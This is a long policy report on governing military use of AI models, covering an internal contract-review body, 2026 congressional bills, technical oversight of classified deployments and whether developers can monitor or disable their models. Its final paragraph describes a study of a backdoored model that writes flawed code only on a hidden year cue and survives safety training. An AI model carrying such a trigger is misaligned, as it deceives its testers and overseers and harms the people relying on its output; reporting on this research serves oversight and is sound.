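Standard 2 covers profiling, by which Turner means drawing conclusions about people from data, however the government obtained it. The company's AI may not produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about individuals from bulk data, including data bought from brokers, unless facts specific to each person already justify the scrutiny. A list of names counts as profiling, which would rule out the one-off searches that Brad Carson thought OpenAI's wording might permit. The AI's own output cannot be grounds for investigating someone, so a person has to find those grounds in other sources.

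A judge must also have approved the scrutiny of American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and of everyone on American soil. The rules are looser abroad. In a war zone, the military may use the model to identify people it did not know about, as long as any attack on them meets Standard 1. Even so, intelligence agencies would probably find Standard 2 harder to accept than Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, because searching bulk records for unidentified suspects is a large part of counterterrorism.

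### Where the model may run, and who audits it

The limits on deployment depend on how much the company can see:

- **Tier 1** is the company's own cloud, where it can monitor use, update its filters and suspend the service.
- **Tier 2** is hardware on the customer's premises with a permanent connection to the company, which keeps the same powers.
- **Tier 3** is an air-gapped system, where the company has none of those powers once it has delivered the model.

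Work that might involve either standard may run only in Tier 1 or Tier 2. In Tier 3 the company would supply narrow models for jobs such as translation or predicting repairs, with other abilities removed thoroughly enough that restoring them would not be worthwhile. Tier 3 licences would expire after 12 months.

This fits classified networks badly, because a developer without its own staff and servers inside them could not supply a model for targeting. Google runs its own isolated cloud and could post cleared employees there to monitor use, which would serve the purpose of Tier 1. But Turner's text puts air-gapped systems in Tier 3 and does not discuss an air-gapped cloud run by the developer.

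Under Turner's proposal, if a customer insists on "all lawful use", the company must be allowed to read the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would then verify compliance. Turner does not specify which records the auditor could inspect, or what happens if the company and the Pentagon cannot agree on an auditor. These gaps matter because the auditor would be the only regular check from outside the company.

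### The seven members and their powers

The chief scientist appoints seven senior employees to the Defense AI Review Body. At least four come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with government. The last is a specialist from another field, such as the laws of war. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and have at least four full-time staff to help them. Turner gave the government teams two seats to soften their opposition, but the members from those teams must stand aside when the body reviews their own team's deals.

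Contracts for logistics, translation and similar work go ahead at once, and the body reviews them within 15 business days. A contract that might involve targeting or profiling has to wait for the body to rule it compliant, in need of modification, or non-compliant. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive may proceed with a non-compliant contract, and the body can't stop them. It can veto only the removal or weakening of the systems that let the company detect violations and suspend service.

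Every year the body would report to all employees who work on the relevant AI how many contracts it reviewed, what it found, how often secrecy limited a review, and how often executives overrode a finding. Executives who wanted to weaken or dissolve the body would have to give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner had in mind how Google dropped the prohibitions in its 2018 principles.

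### An invented contract, day by day

Suppose a military headquarters wants to use a model to nominate targets from drone video and intercepted messages. It would propose 960 targets a day, and four officers working eight-hour shifts would approve or reject them, which leaves two minutes for each. The model would run in a cloud where the developer's cleared staff can monitor it. The table counts business days from the moment the review body has received all the documents.

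| Day | What happens | Turner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | A researcher on the body sees that the contract involves targeting, so nobody may sign it yet | The body decides which papers it needs, including the Pentagon's legal analysis |
| 0 | The body confirms that the file is complete | It has ten business days |
| 6 | Two cleared members report that the officers would have too little time to judge each target | They must give colleagues an unclassified summary |
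| 9 | The body issues a written hold while it waits for answers about the officers' workload | A hold can add ten business days |
| 16 | Five of six members find the contract non-compliant with Standard 1; the seventh negotiated the deal and stands aside | Four members are enough for a review |
| 18 | The chief scientist receives the finding | The body has two business days to report it |
| 20 | She refers it to the chief executive | She has two business days to proceed or refer it |
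| 24 | He writes that commanders can slow the system down, and signs | He has no deadline, but must explain himself in writing before the contract proceeds |
| 30 | The same five members maintain their finding | A simple majority is enough |
| 38 | The body sends the file to a committee of the board, which asks for a briefing and takes no action | Five votes are enough under Standard 1, and six under Standard 2 |
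| Year's end | Staff read that the chief executive overrode one finding and that the body still disagreed | The report leaves out the contract's details and both sides' reasons |

The draft contradicts itself at day 24. One clause requires the written explanation before the contract can proceed, but another gives the executive 30 days to provide it after deciding to proceed. A chief executive who wanted to sign quickly would cite the second clause. The first is stricter and ought to prevail because it deals specifically with unsigned contracts, but a company should resolve the conflict before adopting the text.

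The review delayed this deal by about five weeks without changing it, but the chief executive had to make the decision personally and give a reason. Engineers also gained a right that Google's employees lacked in April. An engineer assigned to the project can ask for its status and would learn within ten business days that it was "non-compliant, leadership override". The company could not then require her to stay on the project or mark her down for leaving. This is close to the personal right of refusal that DeepMind's union organisers want, although it covers only people assigned to a particular deployment.

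After the contract is signed, monitoring might show the officers approving each target in ten seconds. The company must be technically able to suspend the service within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation. But the chief scientist and the chief executive decide whether to suspend it, and in this case the chief executive has already overruled the review body once. He could also choose a milder restriction if cutting off the service would endanger troops.

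### Objections and Turner's replies

Turner made the body "deliberately advisory rather than decisional", presumably because few chief executives would accept a veto. He relies on embarrassment instead, so most of the procedural rules are meant to make the findings credible. How well this would work is uncertain. Google went ahead despite its employees' April letter, so one line in an internal report might not sway the company. But a formal finding by senior colleagues is harder to dismiss than such a letter.

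The plan also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the members and can remove any of them with a written explanation. Turner accepts this, and says the design needs a reasonable chief scientist only long enough to fill the seats. He had hoped Jeff Dean would fill them, but Dean did not take up the idea. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to start a company and that Hassabis took on the title of chief scientist.

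Turner's rules covered such a departure. Dean's authority over the body would have passed to its chair, whom Dean would have chosen. Hassabis would not automatically have gained that authority with the title, and the text does not settle whether a new chief scientist would ever get it back. The chair would also have been the first person to consider the body's own findings, so any override would probably have had to come from the chief executive. A company's lawyers would probably object to that.

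Under Turner's proposal, only two or three members of the review body would hold Top Secret clearances. He wants the majority uncleared so that secrecy rules cannot silence the whole body, and he argues that a cleared member's unclassified summary belongs to the company, not the government. If other members doubt a summary, they could bring in another cleared reviewer.

The government could reasonably argue that a summary may reveal classified facts no matter who writes it. The government also decides who needs to know about a programme, so it could refuse to give the reviewers access. Turner wants the company to decline any contract whose secrecy prevents monitoring, and proposes paying for an outside lawyer if the government threatens a reviewer. Neither step would help much if officials revoked the reviewer's clearance.

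A company lawyer would attend every meeting of the review body so that the company could keep the deliberations confidential under legal privilege. Turner presents this as an advantage for management because people suing the company could not obtain the record, but the company could show parts of it to a court to prove that it had taken care. He cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

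Management would probably get less protection than this suggests. A lawyer's presence does not make an ordinary business discussion privileged, and a company that discloses the helpful part of a privileged record may have to disclose the rest. In the example, the record would show that the chief executive knew about the two-minute reviews. Privilege would also hide the reasons for a finding from employees and the public, even when nothing in them was secret. Turner does let a member who resigns over the handling of findings tell staff the general nature of the disagreement without asking permission.

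Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its model. He replies that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. Such a coalition is hard to imagine, because OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Turner included some provisions as bargaining chips, including the referral to the board on day 38.

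It has become harder to win support for his terms since he wrote them. President Trump's June order directs agencies to prevent the kind of power that a 72-hour suspension clause would create, and under the September appeals court ruling that power might also help justify a supply chain risk designation.

Even if the Pentagon accepted the standards, it might not accept the remedy. Turner treats a confirmed violation as grounds for ending the contract, but Tillipman notes that government contractors usually lack that right unless they negotiate it.

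### Boards and councils that companies have tried

Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board when it bought the laboratory in 2014. It never published the members' names or explained what they could decide. Journalists later reported a single meeting, held in 2015 at Elon Musk's SpaceX headquarters. The founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure for DeepMind, but Google's leadership refused. Hassabis came to doubt that a governance board would do the right thing under pressure, and to rely more on trust between executives. Turner answers that executives face the same pressure because they have company shares and friendships to protect, and that nobody publishes how often they give in.

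In March 2019 Google announced a council of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year and give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Turner's body would avoid a similar dispute by drawing on the company's own staff, but unlike the council's members, they depend on the company for their pay and careers.

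Google's internal reviews have had more effect. By the end of 2018 the company had a staff team for routine cases, a group of senior experts, and a council of executives for the hardest decisions. The reviews led it to hold back a general facial recognition service. They could apparently still stop a military project in 2026, when Google left the drone-swarm challenge. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) describes records that refer to an ethics review before the withdrawal. But Google's official reason was "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

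Two months later Google signed the classified agreement, a general licence with no single project for reviewers to judge. Turner tries to address this by having the body judge each agency and each use separately, even under a single contract. An agency would also have to notify the company before passing the model to another part of government. A review can also end a use already under way, as happened in 2025 when Microsoft cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its services.

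Google has repeatedly moved the people who do this work. In 2024 it moved some of its responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built", as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out again, into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Google may have had good administrative reasons for both moves. Under Turner's 30-day notice rule, employees would at least hear in advance if a reorganisation took AI work away from his review body.

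Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited national security experts, but mostly for purposes other than checking contracts. In August 2025, Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members include former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan. The council advises the company on government uses of AI and working with agencies, and has no announced power over contracts or red lines. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed six months later. The members may have given good advice in private, but Anthropic has not described any part they played in the talks.

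OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. The committee can delay the release of a model, a stronger power than Turner's body could exercise over a contract. But OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee examined the hurried February agreement.

The best evidence on whether an advisory board can restrain a chief executive comes from Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. In May 2022 its ethics board voted eight to four against a trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. Within weeks, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned and publicly explained why, and Axon paused the project. The board had no veto, and its members' protest worked because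 customers and reporters could hear it. Members of Turner's review body could protest only to their colleagues, and on a classified contract they could give few of their reasons.

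## The view that Congress should set the rules

A statute would bind the Pentagon itself, whichever supplier's model it was using, whereas a review body can restrain only the company that sets it up. This is why Turner also wanted legislation in the end. Supporters of this view include people who agree with Anthropic's red lines and people who think no company should have set them.

### Contracts as a substitute for law

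Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" because the rules on military AI come mostly from separate deals between the government and individual suppliers, which bind nobody else. Her best example is OpenAI's surveillance clause, which the company and the government rewrote in response to a public backlash rather than a formal legal review. They could drop the new wording just as easily, whereas repealing a statute takes a public vote in both chambers of Congress.

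A statute would also change what existing contracts allow. An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon do whatever the law allows, so if Congress prohibited a use, every agreement with that clause would immediately stop permitting it, including those that pass through Palantir. A statute would cover open models too. This broad reach is probably the best practical argument for legislation, and the Pentagon is in a weak position to oppose it because Michael's main complaint about Anthropic was that Congress, not a company, should write the rules.

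In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), David Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both red lines but objects to a company setting them. He calls the practice "reverse regulation", in which private firms decide how public institutions may use a technology. He thinks it also takes pressure off Congress, because if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, no legislator would have held a hearing and voters would have learned nothing about the administration's plans.

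The record partly supports him. The Pentagon accepted the two prohibitions for about two years, and Congress enacted neither in that time. The first bill came less than three weeks after the public break. But that sequence also shows that a company can push Congress to act by defending a limit in public.

Gantt argues that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible gap, in reply to those who say that waiting for this Congress is fanciful. He cites the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI and led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The spying had gone on for decades by then, so the example also supports having some limit in place until Congress acts. Anthropic has also asked for a "statutory process", in a separate dispute in June 2026, when the government forced it to disable its newest models.

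### What senators asked in March 2026

Warren wrote two longer letters, dated 23 March, before she requested the May contracts in July (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether it uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, and how it checks the accuracy of the results. She also asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk commercial data, such as people's locations, and analyses it with AI.

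In her letter to Altman, she asked for the signed agreement and questioned what its wording covered. She asked whether a search is "deliberate" if the military collected the data on Americans incidentally, stored it and searched it later. She also asked whether the limit on the "AI system" still applies once the Pentagon has built the model into its own software, and whether the military may use the model to support immigration enforcement. She asked both men to reply by 6 April. In July she was still asking Hegseth for contract terms, so he had evidently not given her everything she wanted.

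Two days after Warren's letters, six Democratic senators sent nine questions to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, with answers due by 3 April (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The senators asked which models each company had supplied, on which networks and at what classification levels, and whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance of Americans. They also asked how a cleared engineer could alert executives who lack clearances to a problem, and whether any contract term stops the company from telling Congress about unlawful use.

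The six senators wrote that Congress has "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules, but that companies may reasonably set conditions "in the interim". The senators had no power to make the companies reply.

### The bills of 2026

Four Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. "Congress is behind," she said in the press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). In June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which sets requirements for human judgment in autonomous weapons.

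The text from two more Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, was the most important because the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee put it into the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how this happened and quotes the main provisions.

| Measure | Operative words | Who would enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
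|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | No autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"; no AI launch of nuclear weapons; no AI monitoring of people in the United States without an individual legal basis | The defense secretary, who could waive the ban on autonomous killing in writing and would have to notify Congress | Introduced 17 March; not law |
| Gillibrand's bill | The Pentagon "may not" use AI to choose nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, to track or score Americans at home, or in most autonomous weapons | An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approves each high-risk use; the armed services committees get notice | Sent to committee 2 June; not law |
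| Schiff's bill | A named commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman review each system before development | Sent to committee 8 June; not law |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; no AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The Pentagon's own reviewers and its operational testing office | Committee approved it 10 June; part of the negotiations on a final text |
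| House defence bill for 2027 | The Pentagon must update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI | The Pentagon | House passed it 22 July; part of the same negotiations |
| Defence act for 2026 | The Pentagon must adopt a policy on AI security and governance within 180 days | The Pentagon | Law since 18 December 2025 |

The wording on Slotkin's bill comes from Responsible Statecraft, and the description of the waiver comes from a summary, congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Her press release described the rule as a ban on killing "without human authorization". That is stronger, because a commander might exercise "appropriate" judgment when he switches a weapon on but never authorise the particular strike. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft thought it "misleading" to say that the bill would prohibit the military's use of AI, and the critic is plainly right about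 most uses.

Gillibrand's bill is the most detailed. It would allow supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases, ships and vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects and not people. This would authorize a response to Michael's drone swarm in advance, much as Turner's standard does. Software that recommends targets, such as Maven, would stay legal, but a senior official would have to certify in writing that the Pentagon had tested it, reviewed its legality and kept adequate logs. The committees would get 15 days' notice before the first use of each category or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards.

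Gillibrand's bill lists the forbidden surveillance acts: linking a person's identity across datasets, mapping their contacts or routines, giving them a risk score, and putting them on a watchlist. This list is much harder to evade than a ban that only mentions "surveillance". Its drafting is flawed, however, because an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises appears only in the last item, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers the others. The rule on purchased data is also weak, since it applies only when the "primary purpose" is to get round existing legal protections.

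Developers would have to report security incidents and alarming model behaviour, in some cases within 72 hours. The list of reportable events covers stolen weights, tampering and models that evade their safeguards, but it does not expressly include a customer using a working model for a forbidden purpose. The reports would go first to Michael's office, which also negotiates with the companies.

Schiff's bill would freeze a set of rules, as OpenAI says its contract does, but would do so openly. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would have to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", even if Hegseth later changed them. The bill would also make a designated commander accountable for each engagement, however much the AI contributed. However, it applies to weapon systems, and the Pentagon could argue that targeting software in a data centre is not a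 weapon system.

### The defence authorisation acts

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so the most likely way to get a rule into law is to attach it to that act. The act for 2026 mostly promotes AI. Besides the security policy, whose deadline fell in mid-June, it requires the Pentagon to bring commercial AI into logistics and to set up research institutes, according to GovWin IQ. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. That was three weeks before Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum, so the act's drafters could not have had the later dispute in mind.

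The Senate committee's bill for 2027 urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI but would also write the core of Directive 3000.09 into law. Liang notes that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The committee tried to supply one by listing features that a system must have, including supervision by operators, a way to stop it, manual control if it fails, and records of how it selected targets. The committee also wants a central repository of failures and near misses. Putting these rules into law would prevent Hegseth from changing them alone, which matters because Trump's June order told him to revise the directive.

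The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Its domestic limits are less specific than those in the Democrats' separate bills, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that they would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Slotkin took the fact that the committee's starting text included such limits as proof of bipartisan support. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she told NOTUS for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

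The House Armed Services Committee deferred much more to the Pentagon. Its bill had a section on a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models next to the one on updating the autonomy policy, according to the committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*.

On 14 July the full Senate failed to begin debate on its bill, voting 50 to 46 in favor when 60 votes were needed (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). The House passed its own version eight days later. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to keep strong limits in the final act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December but did not say in its announcement what had happened to the AI rules. The House and Senate had each released a version that day, according to Aviation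 Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), and neither version was law yet.

### Cleared technical reviewers

Most of these measures leave the Pentagon to check itself. In *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan wants legislators to create independent technical bodies with security-cleared members who can verify that safeguards are "functioning in classified deployments, not merely stated in contract language". Ryan does not say where such a body would sit or what it would examine, but the way Maven handles a request suggests what its members would need.

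Reviewers would first need a legal right of access, even to compartmented programmes, so that officials could not shut them out by denying their need to know. The right would also have to cover Palantir and the cloud companies, which probably hold many of the logs. For each request, reviewers would want the user's identity, the full prompt (including the data that the software added), the model version, the answer, any filter's score, and a record of anyone who overrode a block.

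Reading a random sample of those logs would not be enough. If staff send 100,000 requests a day and reviewers find nothing forbidden in a sample of 3,000, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one request in 1,000 is forbidden, which still allows nearly 100 a day. Reviewers would do better to search for signs of trouble, such as Americans' names, requests that narrowly passed a filter, or officers approving targets within seconds. They should also send forbidden requests, built from invented data, through the live system to see which ones it stops, and confirm that the system is running the version testers approved.

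Several existing bodies could host the reviewers:

- **The operational testing office** is the Senate committee's choice to judge whether AI weapons work as expected. But it answers to the defense secretary, and Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, which may help a little.
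- **The Pentagon's inspector general** has the broadest access, but the president can dismiss whoever holds the post.
- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation**, in the Commerce Department, knows how to test advanced models but has no authority over military systems.
- **GAO** works for Congress, employs cleared auditors and technologists, and has a head whom the president cannot remove. It can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

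GAO seems best placed to check systems after deployment. The testing office seems best placed to run trials beforehand, if Congress restores that office's staff. GAO could not shut a system off itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive powers to GAO's head, because Congress can remove him. GAO's reviewers could report a failed safeguard to the committees, which would have to act through hearings or the budget.

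The reviewers would also need a precise rule to check against. Gillibrand's list would forbid mapping an American's contacts, and reviewers can test whether a system blocks requests to do that. They can't test for "appropriate" judgment in the same way until someone defines the term.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act, probably the best-known AI statute, exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states remain responsible for national security, and the drafters thought international law was a better framework for military AI. A company that sells the same model to civilians in Europe must still meet the Act's civilian rules, but those rules do not govern how an army uses it.

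NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025 for its operational command. The alliance's principles for responsible use of AI cover lawfulness, accountability and the ability to switch a system off. They are political commitments, and no outside body enforces them.

Dutch oversight is closer to Ryan's proposal. A three-member board that includes a technical expert must approve the most intrusive surveillance by the Dutch intelligence services, including the military one, before it starts. A separate committee can inspect the services' computer systems directly. These bodies show that a government can let independent technical reviewers into its secret systems, although neither was designed for language models or targeting.

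Governments agreed at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the states did not decide whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement. Even a binding treaty on weapons would probably not cover surveillance, the subject of one of Anthropic's two red lines.

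### Whether Congress can keep up

Congress takes a year to pass a defence act, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. Goodwin and Salem (2026), who support legislation, acknowledge in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Congress will find it "nearly impossible" to anticipate problems and legislate quickly. They want career civil servants to warn of problems early and to fill in the details of the law through public rulemaking. They cite as a precedent Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies and left the purchasing agencies to write the rules.

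That precedent is an imperfect fit because officials can identify a Chinese supplier more easily than a forbidden use of a general model. Goodwin and Salem suggest barring contractors from supplying AI with mass surveillance capabilities, but any model that can search a large set of records has those capabilities. Their alternative is to make the Pentagon certify that it is not using AI for mass surveillance, which is more workable, especially if someone outside the department can check the certification.

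How quickly a statute becomes outdated also depends on what it regulates. A ban on letting AI launch a nuclear weapon or score Americans for their associations does not depend on how the model works, but a required test or technical definition may be obsolete within a year. Gillibrand deals with this by letting the secretary decide which models count as "frontier" models, which keeps the law current but gives the department some control over who has to report incidents.

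The other main objection is that Congress already oversees secret programmes through its committees. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to tell these committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves. A committee can also respond to one bad programme without writing a rule for every programme.

But committees depend heavily on what the Pentagon chooses to tell them, and a duty to notify is easy to break. In 2014 the Pentagon exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO found that the Pentagon had spent money illegally, but nobody was prosecuted. In the March letters, Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and five co-signers, four of whom sit on Armed Services, asked private companies which AI models the military had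 and on which networks. This suggests that the Pentagon had not told them, though they may have wanted some answers on the public record.

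## Can a developer see or stop what happens on a classified network?

The six senators who wrote to OpenAI, Amazon and xAI wanted facts that the Pentagon had apparently not given them. A developer can supply such facts only if it knows how the military uses its model, and whether it knows depends mainly on who runs the servers. OpenAI argues for technical control on the assumption that a developer can see and block a forbidden request. The Google employees who want to refuse all classified work argue that their company could not see or block such requests. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the company could interfere too much with the military's use of its model.

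| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can stop | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service with the developer's own filters and cleared staff (OpenAI's direct agreement) | Requests its filters check, and whatever its cleared staff may read | Single requests, if the contract lets its filters prevail | OpenAI's own description |
| Air-gapped copy that the customer or a contractor runs (Claude Gov) | Nothing directly | Nothing already installed, though it can withhold the next version | Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government did not rebut |
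| Model inside an intermediary's product or cloud (Claude in Maven, OpenAI's models through Microsoft) | Whatever the intermediary passes on | Whatever the intermediary agrees to stop | Court record and Microsoft's announcement |

Claude in Maven ran on an air-gapped network, inside an intermediary's product, so Anthropic had less control than any other developer whose situation is publicly known.

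### What a developer can see

OpenAI wrote in February that its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote the memo on the day OpenAI won the business his company had lost. Neither company has published evidence from the classified system.

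OpenAI's claim is plausible for some uses, but a cloud-only deployment gives the company less oversight than it seems to. A cloud inside a classified network has no open connection to OpenAI's offices, so staff cannot monitor requests from there. The classifiers have to run inside the network, and someone with a clearance has to read what they flag. That person needs permission to take any of it outside. OpenAI has not described these steps, but they follow from how the networks work.

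The company can also verify compliance with some red lines more easily than others. If an analyst asks for a list of Americans who attended a protest, the request itself is evidence of surveillance. A request to rank six missile launchers by threat reveals much less about autonomous weapons, because that red line depends on what happens after the model answers. OpenAI's logs might show that the model ranked one launcher first at 14:02, but not whether a colonel then studied the target for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds. Any record of that would be in Maven or in the Pentagon's command systems, which OpenAI does not run.

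An intermediary can unintentionally hide even surveillance from the developer. Suppose Palantir's software uses an ordinary database search to match phone locations against a list of addresses, then sends the model the movements of 40 numbered devices to summarise. The model receives no names and no hint that the devices belong to Americans. A developer that could read every prompt would probably still miss the surveillance, but someone with access to Palantir's logs could find it.

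Anthropic could not read any prompts. The only information it is known to have received about a military operation came by word of mouth, when one of its executives asked a software vendor about the use of Claude. At a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) summarised live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, James Harlow, for the government, told Judge Lin that the question alone had worried the vendor. He said it was not for any company executive to ask how and why the military uses its technology, and he would not repeat the question in public because it concerned active operations.

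If Harlow is right, a developer behind an intermediary cannot see how its model is used and should not ask. That supports the Google employees' case better than anything in their letter. Michael must have heard about the question from someone, most likely the intermediary vendor. A company that gets much of its income from the Pentagon will probably be quicker to report a developer's doubts to the Pentagon than to tell the developer what the Pentagon is doing.

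Amodei admitted that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, which is consistent with developers having limited visibility into classified use. Others may have been able to find out. An official with access to the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor could have sorted the prompts by score and read the hundred riskiest. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has said whether anyone did this.

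### What cleared staff could do with what they learn

Cleared engineers can notice things that logs don't record, such as officers approving a list of targets without opening the files behind it. OpenAI's contract lets its engineers work where they might see this, but it gives them a support job. If an engineer starts auditing the people she is there to help, they may stop inviting her to meetings.

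If an AI company's employee did find a forbidden use, she could report it to the inspector general or Congress, but telling her own company would be harder. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but its executives would have to make that decision, and she could give the details only to those with the right clearance and a need to know. She could perhaps tell anyone else that she recommended ending the contract, without saying why.

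An executive would need extraordinary trust in one employee to give up a major government customer on that basis. No company appears to have publicly answered the senators' question about how such a warning would reach executives without clearances. Until one does, OpenAI's right to terminate is less useful than it looks, because the people who hold it may never learn that they should use it.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

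The clearest evidence on whether a developer can stop what happens on a classified network comes from the two lawsuits, in which the government changed its position. In his risk memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

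Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, contradicted him under oath. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'," he wrote, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He added that the company's staff could not log in to a Pentagon system, and that any update needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider. Ramasamy has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he also knows the subject from six years at Amazon Web Services, where he oversaw AI for government clients, some of them on classified systems, according to AIChief.

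His explanation is technically sound. An installed model is a fixed file that does not learn from the questions people ask it, so it cannot "degrade as new data is introduced", the "drift" that Michael had also warned about. To give the Pentagon a different Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and hand it over. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

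A week after his first declaration, Michael filed a second that dropped any mention of a shutdown and discussed only the risk in updates. In April, Anthropic repeated its denial in a 96-page filing to the appeals court in Washington (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, WJXT, 2026). By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". So the two sides no longer disagree about the installed copy, which Anthropic could not alter or turn off.

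There is still disagreement about new versions of a model. Harlow told Lin that a buyer can't check a model against its specification the way an armourer can take apart and check a rifle, so each new version gives the developer a chance to add a guardrail without disclosing it. Lin asked whether the same was true of each new shipment of drones. Harlow answered that these models are far larger and more opaque than ordinary software.

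In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have approved the model. The Pentagon's realistic prompts are good at finding a model that does its job badly, but much worse at finding one that misbehaves only on a cue the testers don't know.

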